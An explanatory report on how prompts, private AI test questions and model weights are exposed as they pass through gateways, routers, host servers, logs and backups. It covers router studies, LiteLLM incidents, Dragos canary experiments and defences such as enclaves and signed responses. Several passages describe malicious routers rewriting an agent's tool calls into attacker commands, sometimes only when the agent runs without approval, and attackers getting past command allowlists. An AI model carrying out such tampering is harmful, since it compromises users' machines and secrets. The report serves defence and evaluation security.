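# Protecting AI test data and model weights in proxies, caches and other intermediary systems

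## Which systems hold AI data and models along the way?

Most people who use a large language model send text over the internet to a company that runs it, often through other companies, and each system on the route may hold a readable copy for a moment or for months. The model itself is a set of files, which engineers copy from the machines that trained it to the machines that answer requests. Here, an intermediary is any system that handles or stores such data or files between their owner and their intended use. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, uses the word more narrowly, for the resellers, aggregation platforms and gateways that relay traffic between developers and model companies. The wider sense is more useful for tracing leaks, since a log server can leak a prompt as easily as a reseller can.

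Custody means the power to read or copy an asset, and how long that power lasts. The extent of the power often doesn't indicate its duration. For example, a gateway (software or a service that receives requests for many models and forwards them) may process the full text of a request and discard it within a second, while a backup that nobody opens may hold the same text for a year.

### The three assets

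Prompts are the text and files that users send to a model, and they often contain personal or legally regulated information. If someone copies them, the owner loses privacy but may never notice, because the originals stay where they were.

Test questions with their answers belong to evaluators, who write them to measure what a model can do. If the questions end up in a later model's training data (contamination), a high score may reflect memory instead of ability, and the test is no longer valid. On the network a test question is just one more prompt, and the six classes of asset that Zhou and colleagues list have no separate entry for it. The harm works differently, though. Removing the patient's name from a medical record protects the patient to some degree. Removing the evaluator's name from a test question protects nothing, because the question is the secret. The answer key is easier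 to guard: the model has to read the question, but scoring can happen on the evaluator's own machine. (That advantage disappears if the evaluator asks a second hosted model to do the marking, because the question, the key and the response then all travel as a new prompt.)

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can run the model. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It loses that control over a stolen copy, which it cannot recall and which the thief can retrain. A copy of a small model also takes up little space. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) uses a compressed model with 14 billion weights, and its file of about 9 gigabytes fits on a cheap USB stick.

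### Encryption in transit, at rest and in use

Encryption scrambles readable data, or plaintext, so that only someone with the right key can recover it. Google Cloud's documentation distinguishes encryption at rest, which protects stored data, from encryption in transit, which protects data moving between two points, and encryption in use, which protects data during processing. The first two are routine at large providers. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, for stored data and TLS 1.2 or higher, the protocol that secures web connections, for data in transit.

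Encryption in use is much less common. A processor normally computes on plaintext, so whoever controls the machine can read its memory during the computation. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, cites a cloud service as an example of this risk. Enclaves are designed to address it. They are hardware-isolated environments whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

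TLS protects data only between the two ends of a connection. When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate, the program checks that the certificate matches the name it meant to reach, and the two sides agree on fresh keys that nobody else has. The internet provider and the owner of the office Wi-Fi then see only scrambled bytes. If the program has connected to a gateway, the gateway is the far end. It decrypts the request, a step called TLS termination, and reads which model the user wants. It then opens a second TLS connection to that model's host and encrypts the same text again.

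Customers voluntarily enter the gateway's address as the destination, as Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, so the gateway can read their requests without breaking in. Network equipment can also forward an encrypted connection without reading it, as a tunnel, but a tunnel can't choose a model based on the request or reuse an earlier answer, and people use gateways largely for such services. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied gateways sold to developers as routers and concluded that these gateways have full plaintext access to every request in flight. The researchers add that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model, so the customer cannot verify that the text arrived unaltered.

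Gateways also form chains. In an example Crosley retells from that study, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller draws on a larger aggregator, which sends requests through the gateway company OpenRouter to the host. All four can read everything, but the developer has configured only the reseller and can't see the others.

Connecting directly to the host removes some intermediaries but may not remove all of them. According to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, requests to its American and European regional addresses pass through a service of Cloudflare, a network company, so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. A customer who uses no gateway therefore still relies on a second company at the point of decryption.

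### The path of one test question

Suppose an evaluator sends one private chemistry question through a gateway to a hosted model. The table shows the ordinary route the question would take, without enclaves or special agreements.

| Stop | Who can read the question there | Why a copy exists | What ends the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's machine | The evaluator, and other programs running under the same account | The test software needs it, and usually saves a transcript | The evaluator deletes it |
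| Gateway | The gateway's operator and any logging service it uses | Routing, billing, fault-finding | The request finishes, or the gateway's retention period runs out |
| Host's entry server | The host, and any network company that decrypts for it | Checking the customer's credentials, limits and content rules | The request finishes, unless a log keeps it |
| Model server | Administrators of the machine | The model has to compute on it | Other data overwrites the memory |
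| KV cache | Administrators of the machine, who must first reconstruct the text | Speeding up later requests that begin the same way | The server needs the space, or a time limit passes |
| Logs and saved state | Staff and programs with permission | Detecting abuse, continuing a conversation, running features | The retention period ends, or the customer deletes it |
| Backups | Backup administrators | Recovery after a failure | The backup expires |

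The model server makes several copies of each prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random identifier in each prompt and searched the server program's memory for it after the model had answered. They found it in several places, because the steps that parse the request, wrap it in the model's template and split it into tokens each produce their own version of the text. Wiping memory removed only some of this leftover text. The researchers tested software for running models on personal computers, so the result doesn't measure what a commercial host leaves behind. But a commercial server has to parse and convert requests in much the same way, and its customers can't search its memory to check.

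The KV cache holds the intermediate results (keys and values) that the model computes from a prompt. These correspond so closely to the input that someone who obtains them may be able to work back to the words. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) says that production systems almost always keep the cache in plaintext while processing it, moving it between machines and storing it, even where the user's own connection is encrypted. Prompt caching keeps the KV cache of a prompt so that a later request with the same beginning runs faster. OpenAI's guide says that the key and value data that prompt caching may store is encrypted, held on the local GPU machine and kept for 24 hours at most. The two statements can both be true, because the first is a generalisation about the industry and the second is a later statement by one company about its own storage. Encrypted storage doesn't protect the cache during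 reuse, because an ordinary GPU has to work on the decrypted values.

Logs are likely to keep the question longest by design. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for API inputs and outputs, and also allows longer storage for legal reasons and to enforce the company's usage policy.

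Saved state is separate from these logs, and evaluators in particular can overlook it. OpenAI's endpoint (an address for one particular feature) for running evaluations keeps saved data until the customer deletes it. It isn't eligible for zero data retention, under which a host promises not to store prompts and answers after processing. The same rules apply to batch jobs and uploaded files. An evaluator who uses the evaluation endpoint, or submits a thousand questions as a batch to save money, may therefore leave the whole test on the host's servers. A single request to the ordinary endpoint would leave much less there.

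Backups can keep data past any of these periods. Deleting a record from a live database does not remove it from last night's backup, which remains until its own expiry date. A promise to delete data within 30 days means all copies will be gone by then only if it also covers backups.

### The path of a weight file

Guidance on protecting model weights tends to list controls. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, recommends restricting access by role, encrypting weights at rest and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, but it doesn't trace the weights from one copy to the next. The details vary by company, but a large model usually takes roughly the following route.

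During training, the weights are spread across the memory of many accelerators, each holding a part. Periodically, the training software writes a checkpoint, a full snapshot, to shared storage so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Engineers with access to that storage can read the checkpoints, and one from late in training is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints last until a person or a clean-up rule deletes them, and teams may keep some, for instance to compare versions.

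The finished weights then go to central storage or to a registry, a catalogue from which other machines fetch models. Storage administrators can read them there, and so can any program whose account has permission. At this stage, copies are made for each region and each compressed variant, and more are made for fine-tuned versions and backups. Withdrawing a model from public use doesn't delete these copies.

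The weights finally reach the machines that answer requests. Each machine downloads the file to a local disk so that it can restart quickly, then loads the weights into main memory and then into GPU memory. Without an enclave, an administrator of the machine can read all three copies. The copies in memory disappear when the program stops, but the copy on disk stays until someone wipes it. If the model's developer rents these machines, the cloud company's staff might also be able to reach the file.

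The weights usually pass through fewer companies than the test question does, since answering a request doesn't require sending the model anywhere. But they exist in more copies, and for longer. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a prototype that makes most of those copies useless to a thief. The model file stays encrypted in storage. To get the decryption key, a rented machine must produce an attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. A separate service checks this report against a policy and releases the key only if the machine passes. The weights are readable only inside the machine's enclave.

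### Access control and keys

Access control is the set of rules about who may do what. A system first checks who is asking, using a password, a hardware token or a secret string called an API key, and then looks up what that account may read, change or delete. Role-based control assigns permissions to a job rather than a person, so an engineer who changes teams should lose access to the old team's files. Programs also have accounts, so an attacker who steals the credentials of a log-processing program can read whatever that program can read.

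Encryption doesn't replace these rules. Encryption at rest protects a database's records if someone steals the disk, but the database decrypts them automatically for every account that has permission, so someone who steals the login for one of those accounts can still read them.

Much then depends on key management, which covers who holds the keys and who can ask to use them. The government guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends encrypting weights, outputs and logs at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that decrypts data on request and is designed not to release the keys. This stops a thief from copying the key along with the data, but an intruder who has taken over a server authorized to use the module can still have the data decrypted.

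Some hosts also offer customer-managed encryption keys, without which the host cannot read the data it has stored. OpenAI sells this as Enterprise Key Management. If the customer withdraws a key, every copy encrypted under it becomes unreadable at once, including any left in backups. The host still needs plaintext while the model is running, so these keys give the customer control only over stored data.

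### Four adversaries

An outside intruder starts with no legitimate access and looks for a stolen password, an unpatched server or a service left open to the internet. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Each is a potential target, though not necessarily compromised. TLS, encryption at rest and access control mainly protect against this kind of intruder.

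A dishonest intermediary is already inside all three. It receives plaintext as part of its normal work and then keeps, sells or alters it. Zhou and colleagues, who put providers and intermediaries into one class, assume that this class can see all prompts and outputs, and list swapping in a different model and misreporting usage among its typical aims. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes a milder, "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, which runs the service faithfully because customers would leave if they caught it tampering, but analyses the text that passes through. Even this provider can compromise a private test, because the harm consists entirely of reading and keeping the questions. The same paper assumes that the customer is curious too and will try to learn the provider's weights. A private test on a private model is hard to arrange because the evaluator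 and the model's owner can each be a threat to the other.

Hosts serve many customers from shared hardware, so one customer can be a threat to another. Usually such a customer sees no content and can only measure how fast the server responds, but sometimes the separation between customers fails outright. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, that let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 of their controlled trials.

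An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the job requires. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, considers this danger greater on a rented cloud than on a company's own premises, because the developer neither knows nor controls who can reach the infrastructure and the data on it. The review also notes that CVSS, a common scoring system for the severity of security flaws, cannot represent this difference, so a risk register built on CVSS scores will rate the two arrangements alike. Unlike a dishonest intermediary, a company whose insider misuses data may fully intend to keep its promises. Its retention policy does not restrict what an individual administrator can do, so limiting that requires access controls and deletion.

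The same person can move between these groups. An intruder who takes over a gateway can read everything its operator could, including any stored data, so a customer has reason to care how much data even an honest operator keeps.

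## What can a gateway or router read and keep?

A gateway's customer opens an account and receives a key that works only there. The customer's program sends that key with a request in a format that a model company would accept. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the gateway then checks the key, chooses one of its own accounts with a model company, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It passes the answer back and records how many tokens (the short pieces of text that hosts charge for) the customer used. Many gateways also cap each customer's usage and retry failed requests through another account. Some log the text as well, or cache answers so that a repeated question doesn't have to go to the model again.

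The gateway could do several of these steps without reading the text. It needs only the key to check a key and the model's name to choose an account, and the host reports the token count. Translation does require the text, because model companies arrange messages and settings differently, and a gateway that offers one format for all of them has to take each request apart and rebuild it. The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies can install on their own servers, call faithful translation their "core job". Answer caches and content filters also need the text.

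An ordinary gateway decrypts every request, so it receives the text even when a given step doesn't need it. The operator can store that text without changing anything the customer can see.

### Many keys in one place

A gateway holds the keys for each model company so that its customers don't have to manage them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* uses the example of LiteLLM, where one installation can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, and may also have permissions in its owner's cloud account and connections to internal tools.

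Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoy installations of AI software and recorded the attacks. On the LiteLLM decoys, some attackers searched the running program's memory for the master key, because it wasn't in any file on the disk. Disk encryption wouldn't have stopped them, and encrypting the stored keys separately may not help much either. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the security company Obsidian had found three LiteLLM flaws that, combined, let a low-privilege user take over the server. That user would gain every provider key, the secrets that decrypt stored credentials, and all prompts and responses passing through. LiteLLM's developers fixed all three flaws in version 1.83.14.

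Someone who steals a provider key can run up a large bill. If the key also has permission to read files saved at the host, the thief can download any test batches stored there, which may be worse for an evaluator.

### The study of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues looked for dishonest gateways among 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected the free ones from public communities.

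Crosley describes the procedure from the paper's full text. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent, a program that lets a model do work on a computer. The model sends the agent tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a command to run, and the agent executes them. The researchers ran every returned tool call in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious runs. The traffic also contained canaries, in this case working credentials for Amazon's cloud (AWS) and the private key to an Ethereum wallet.

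The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They counted an AWS canary credential only if someone later used it and they could attribute the activity to that credential.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into responses | 1 | 8 |
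| Hid the injection until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Used an AWS canary | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

A short trial can miss tampering, as the two routers with triggers show. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered responses only when the agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without human approval. There may be other triggers that the researchers never set off.

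Altered responses also threaten test data. If an altered response contains a malicious command and an agent runs it on the machine where an evaluator keeps the answer key, the command can copy the key.

These figures don't give a rate for gateways in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that its sample came from grey markets, where problems are most likely, and that 28 paid routers are too few for a stable estimate. The zeros in the paid column are therefore weak evidence. If one in ten such routers stole credentials, a random sample of 28 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The 17 canary cases are also hard to attribute, because any router in a chain could have leaked the credential.

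For private tests, the study's larger gap is that it couldn't count how many routers kept prompts. Amazon has a record when someone uses a stolen AWS key, but copying a test question leaves no such record, so a router that never used a canary key may still have saved everything it forwarded.

### A leaked key and weak relays

Liu and colleagues then tested how a router that looks honest could expose its customers. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people generated 100 million tokens with it, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Crosley, the researchers couldn't always tell whether the key had been reused by a router operator, someone further along a chain of relays, or an unrelated person.

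In the other experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured relays on 20 internet domains and 20 separate IP addresses. The relays drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts and later became part of routes that real agents were using. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays. The researchers could see roughly 13 gigabytes of prompts and responses, including 99 credentials, across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The researchers kept only aggregate figures and hashes (one-way fingerprints of the data).

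The people behind those sessions couldn't see that their requests passed through a decoy. This lack of visibility probably matters more to an evaluator than the nine malicious routers. An evaluator who checks the first operator's reputation, or signs a contract with it, learns little about a relay that the operator may not have examined.

### The LiteLLM package compromise

Running a gateway in-house removes the outside operator but still means trusting the software's source. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Even that short window mattered because LiteLLM is downloaded so often. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads in the preceding month,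 an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes, although many of those would have been older versions.

The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. It then sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's list of what the code targeted doesn't include prompts, but the code was inside the gateway's server program, so it was in a good position to read them.

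Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever the team built a release. The build system did not specify a version of Trivy, so it downloaded a compromised copy. All build steps shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could read the long-lived publishing credentials stored there. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Dholakia and Jaff's account is more convincing because they could inspect their own build system, and Willison (2026), a software developer, reached the same view on the day of the attack. However, LiteLLM's investigation was still open when they published their account.

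Installations that used LiteLLM's official container image did not receive the bad packages, because the image specifies exact package versions. The developers removed those packages, replaced their credentials and released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system with isolated steps. They also began signing their container images so that users can check where an image came from.

### Two flaws in LiteLLM's access checks

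On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two LiteLLM flaws that anyone with an account on an affected gateway could exploit. Both flaws were already public. The entry for one in OSV, a public database of software flaws, dates from 6 April (*CVE-2026-35029*, 2026). Crosley dates the fix for the other, CVE-2026-59823, to 17 April and its advisory to 17 September.

CVE-2026-35029 let any logged-in LiteLLM user change the gateway's configuration, which should have required administrator rights. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) reports that an attacker could use this to read files on the server, take over administrator accounts and run code. Version 1.83.0 added the missing authorization check. No setting could close the gap in older versions, so operators who couldn't upgrade could only limit who received a key.

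CVE-2026-59823 is a server-side request forgery flaw in LiteLLM that let a user make the server send requests to a destination it should refuse. LiteLLM attached the provider's key to these requests, so whoever controlled the destination received the key. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* notes that an attacker could get the key this way without breaking into OpenAI, Anthropic or any other provider. Version 1.83.9 fixed the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point advises replacing stored provider keys if there is any sign that an unauthorized user reached the gateway before the upgrade.

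The same kind of fault has appeared in LiteLLM before and since. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) records it in version 1.38.10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a later case, which also exposed provider keys because the software didn't check every setting a user could supply. An operator who upgraded only to 1.83.9 would still have that flaw. Crosley found that releases from 1.97.0 onwards fall outside the affected ranges of all eleven LiteLLM advisories that one database added on 1 October.

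### How the defences hold up

Connecting directly to the host avoids malicious routers, hidden relays and flaws in gateway accounts. It wouldn't necessarily have avoided the March compromise, because some programs install LiteLLM as a component without their users knowing. A private gateway gives less protection than a direct connection. It excludes the marketplace operators, but the March attack and both access flaws affected companies that ran LiteLLM themselves.

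Short-lived, narrowly scoped keys limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. An AWS key that expired after an hour would have been useless to a router that waited a day to try it, but not to one that tried it immediately. An Ethereum private key doesn't expire. Pooling keys in a gateway makes narrow scoping harder, because a key shared by every customer has to allow everything any of them needs. Separate keys for each project, with spending limits, would contain the damage better. But an intruder who still controls the gateway can take each new key as it arrives, and no key policy protects a prompt that someone has already copied.

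A gateway can also log metadata without content, recording the time, account, model, token count and any error. An intruder would then see only the prompts that pass through during the break-in. This helps if someone takes over an honest operator's server, but a dishonest operator could promise to log only metadata and keep the content anyway. Logging only metadata also makes faults and attacks harder to investigate. One of the measures that Liu and colleagues tested is a log of complete requests and responses. Crosley suggests keeping such a log on the customer's side, where the router can't reach it, and removing secrets from it first.

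#### Redaction before sending

Redaction removes sensitive text before it leaves the customer's machine. Suppose an agent reads a settings file that contains a database password. A local program replaces the password with a label and records what the label stands for. The model writes a command using the label, and the local program puts the real password back just before the command runs, so the gateway never receives the password.

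Redaction could have protected the AWS canaries, since AWS keys have a recognizable format that a filter can search for. Passwords that look like ordinary words are easier to miss. A malicious router can also exploit the step that restores the secret. If it changes the command to send the placeholder elsewhere, the local program will insert the real password and send it there. Redaction therefore works best alongside a check on where commands may send data.

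A redaction filter inside the gateway can keep personal details from reaching the host, but the gateway has to read those details to remove them. For a private test, redaction can remove the test's name and any answers left in the file by mistake, but not the question.

#### Encryption past the gateway

To hide the question from the gateway's operator, the customer has to encrypt it for a destination that the operator can't read. That could be the host, if the host supported it. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, which doesn't need the host's cooperation. It puts the small part of the gateway that handles text into an enclave. Before sending anything, a program on the customer's machine checks the enclave's attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the expected code. The enclave then decrypts the request and opens a new encrypted connection to one of a fixed set of providers.

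All four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to each request, and customers have to trust 851 lines of its code. The operator can still see the account, the provider, and the length and timing of messages. The provider still receives the question in plaintext. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the enclave and attacks that infer its contents from the processor's behaviour.

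AEGIS protects the pooled keys less than it protects the prompts. The operator's ordinary server chooses the account and passes its key into the enclave, so an intruder on that server could not read the prompts but could still steal provider keys, as in the LiteLLM cases.

#### Signed responses

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses. As Crosley describes it, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a fresh random number supplied by the customer, whose program would check the signature before running anything. The check would have caught all nine routers that injected code, and would also catch a router that secretly substituted a cheaper model. The researchers found no major provider offering such signatures for tool calls. Signatures would not have prevented the 17 canary cases, because the router reads the request before the provider has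 anything to sign.

Until signatures exist, customers can check commands themselves. In the researchers' synthetic tests, a filter that allowed only approved web domains and packages stopped every plain attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But in a simple follow-up test, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by placing their code on an approved domain.

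#### What the gateway's functions rule out

Some of these defences conflict with the reasons people use gateways. The table covers the case where the operator runs each function on an ordinary server.

| Function | What the operator must read | Defences it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage limits | Account and token counts | None |
| Choosing among accounts at one host | Model name | None |
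| Retrying with a different company | The request, unless the customer encrypts it again | Encryption to a single host |
| Translating between formats | The whole request and response | Encryption past the gateway; signatures, unless the signed original is passed on too |
| Caching answers | The prompt and the answer | Encryption past the gateway; metadata-only storage; signatures that include a fresh number |
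| Filtering or redacting content | The whole prompt | Encryption past the gateway |
| Logging text to investigate faults | The whole exchange | Encryption past the gateway; metadata-only logs |

AEGIS keeps its trusted code small partly by not translating requests, so customers have to write each one in the chosen provider's own format. A gateway could instead do translation or caching inside the enclave. Xie and colleagues note that some earlier enclave-based gateways do transform requests, but the customer then has more code to audit before trusting the attestation.

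## Do AI hosts keep prompts they promise not to keep?

The host that finally receives a request normally has to read it, whichever gateway the customer uses. Many hosts promise zero data retention (ZDR), usually with exceptions, but customers can't see what a host keeps, just as they can't see what a gateway keeps. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing defences watch an organization's own computers and network boundary, so the organization can see little of what happens to its plaintext once it reaches a language-model service.

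Canaries offer an indirect check. The study of 428 routers planted a few in its traffic, mainly to catch credential theft by gateways. Later in 2026 Dragos, an industrial security company, planted them in about two million prompts to see what happens further along the route.

### How a canary traces a leak

The sender first creates a secret, such as a password, a web link or a key to a cloud account, that nobody could guess and that has no legitimate use. The sender puts it in one prompt, sends that prompt once, to one host, and notes the time, the model, the gateway and the privacy setting. After that, the sender only has to watch for someone using the secret.

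Each kind of secret triggers an alert differently. Dragos's AWS keys were real keys to empty accounts, so Amazon's logs recorded every attempt to use them. A link leads to a server the sender controls, which records the visitor's address and the time. NVIDIA describes a more sensitive type, a unique hostname that triggers an alert as soon as any computer looks it up, even if no connection follows. It also notes that well-placed canaries need almost no maintenance and raise few false alarms.

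Suppose someone sends an AWS key to a single host on 3 August, in a request marked zero data retention (ZDR), and a stranger tries the key that evening. Someone must have taken the key from a system that held the prompt, but the attempt doesn't show which one, because the gateway and the sender's own machine held the prompt too.

A visit to a planted link doesn't always prove that the host stored the prompt. A visit two seconds after the request arrives may come from the host's software downloading an image for the model. A model with web access might also open the link itself, so the sender should turn off web access. A visit three weeks later is much stronger evidence, because someone must have kept the link in the meantime.

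The absence of canary alerts proves less than an alert does. As in the router study, copying the text doesn't trigger an alert, and a thief may try only some of the keys. If a thief tries a random 1% of stolen keys, there is about a 37% chance that none of 100 stolen canaries will trigger an alert. Getting that chance below 5% takes roughly 300 canaries. Canaries sent in September also can't reveal an interception that begins in October.

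To locate a leak, the sender can submit the same request by several routes, with a different canary in each copy. The table shows an example with three routes: directly to host X, through a gateway to host X, and through the same gateway to host Y.

| Canaries that someone later uses | Likeliest place of the leak |
|---|---|
| Both that went to host X | Host X |
| Both that went through the gateway | The gateway |
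| Only the one that went through the gateway to host X | A relay between the two, or the gateway's account at host X |
| All three | The sender's own machine or list of canaries, or a supplier that both hosts use |

One trial of this kind can mislead, because a thief who tries only a few keys may happen to pick a pattern that points to the wrong company. The sender needs to repeat the trial many times on each route.

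#### Mapping the route

Comparing routes works only if the sender knows which companies are on them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos mapped the routes with a method like traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines an internet packet passes through. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. When a router receives an error from the next system, it wraps that error inside its own message, so the sender can trace the chain of systems from the nested messages.

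Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. The method only detects systems that leave some sign, so it would probably miss a relay that never fetches images and writes its own error messages.

### Theft at three hosts

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the experiment from July to November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports three provider breaches, prompt theft and ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. Dragos has not named the three hosts. According to KBY Technologies, none of them knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

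The earliest break-in was in mid-July. The largest came in late October, when an attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each of those keys in only one request, all to the same host and during a few short windows. The attacker obtained every request sent in those windows. A leak from Dragos's own records is therefore unlikely, since a thief with those records would have had keys sent to many hosts on many dates.

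Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests at the host's entry point, not deeper in its systems. The rejected requests are evidence against the model server and the KV cache as the source, because they should never have reached either. But the attacker could instead have read the keys from a log, because an entry server may record the requests it rejects. KBY Technologies also cautions that the entry point is Dragos's interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

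If Dragos is right, the copying probably happened before the host applied any retention setting. In that case, a host could delete every prompt as promised and attackers could still have copies of them all. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests did carry a ZDR flag.

#### What the thieves did with the keys

In some cases the attacker tested a key within hours. KBY Technologies reports that the attacker then listed the account's stored files and searched the two AWS services where companies keep passwords and settings. Next, the attacker tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, and to create new user accounts that would have kept access open after the owner cancelled the original key. In total, the attacker made tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

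Dragos thinks that one attacker had broken into two of the hosts at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both, almost immediately and together. That is reasonable, but a supplier shared by both hosts, or a buyer who got the keys from two different thieves, could produce the same pattern. On 1 November the same attacker also began using ARTEX, a penetration-testing program driven by a language model, but only to check that keys it already had still worked. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* says that ARTEX has been linked to several recent attacks. ARTEX's name appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic, so its use is weak evidence of who was responsible.

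All this activity targeted cloud accounts, and it was visible only because the attacker tried the keys. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that the hosts processed real customers' requests alongside the planted ones, and that the thieves almost certainly copied those too. If an evaluator had sent a private test question to the affected host during one of the October windows, the thief would probably have it now, and the theft would have triggered no alert.

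### Sellers who logged what passed through

Some of the other leaks happened in an open inference marketplace, where independent sellers offer to run models at prices they set themselves. Dragos found sellers who listed models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected the prompts that arrived. Cybernews reports that the sellers used standard logging features and didn't exploit a flaw or bypass the marketplace's controls.

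The canaries exposed these sellers because people tried out what they had read. Visitors on what looked like home internet connections opened the planted links and guessed at login pages by hand. KBY Technologies describes a Mac user on a French home broadband line who took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's server as its administrator. A more disciplined seller would not have used the canaries, so the experiment probably undercounts this kind of collection.

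Customers could end up in the marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found one router quietly forwarding part of its traffic there. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

Whether the sellers broke a promise depends on what they told customers, and some may have promised nothing. The result is the same for an evaluator either way. A contract with the router would help only if it also restricted where the router could send the questions.

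### Requests marked ZDR

The most direct evidence of ignored privacy settings concerns a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos doesn't name. Between July and October, the laboratory fetched the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. KBY Technologies puts the share at about two-thirds for requests marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or closed to data collection, so these apparently fared no better than the others.

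An opened link does not prove that a laboratory stored the prompt, because the laboratory could in principle open links automatically while handling a request and then discard everything. The delays before some links were opened make it unlikely that this explains every case. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened links from ZDR requests several days after Dragos had sent them, and Cybernews quotes Dragos on links opened months after a single request.

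In one case, somebody posted a link from a Dragos prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had already told the provider about the link but had disclosed only its first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest elsewhere. KBY Technologies concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The person could also have used a saved list of links, but keeping such a list would still mean keeping part of the prompt. It's unclear whether this prompt carried a ZDR flag.

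The same scraper (a program that collects content automatically) also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts selling the laboratory's models. Its visits indicate that at least some of these prompts, or the links in them, reached the laboratory, though a customer might assume that an American host runs such a model on its own machines. According to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first service that receives a prompt.

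A ZDR request can therefore leak even if the host keeps its promise, because an intruder can copy the prompt on arrival. It can also leak because the host passes it to a company that never agreed to the same terms. The host breaks its promise in the plain sense only if it stores the prompt itself, outside any stated exception. Dragos's results suggest that this happened, but not all of the leaked ZDR requests leaked this way.

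The evidence here also doesn't support a general failure rate. Techno-Science notes that the study doesn't show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. Dragos is a security company reporting its own experiment, and outsiders can't check its claims about hosts it hasn't named. Several hosts later published disclosures that provide some independent support.

### OpenRouter's response

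On 22 November OpenRouter, the gateway company, announced that it had removed three hosts from its platform and notified customers who might have been affected. It also removed 125 endpoints (each roughly one model offered by one host) from its list eligible for zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. OpenRouter said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

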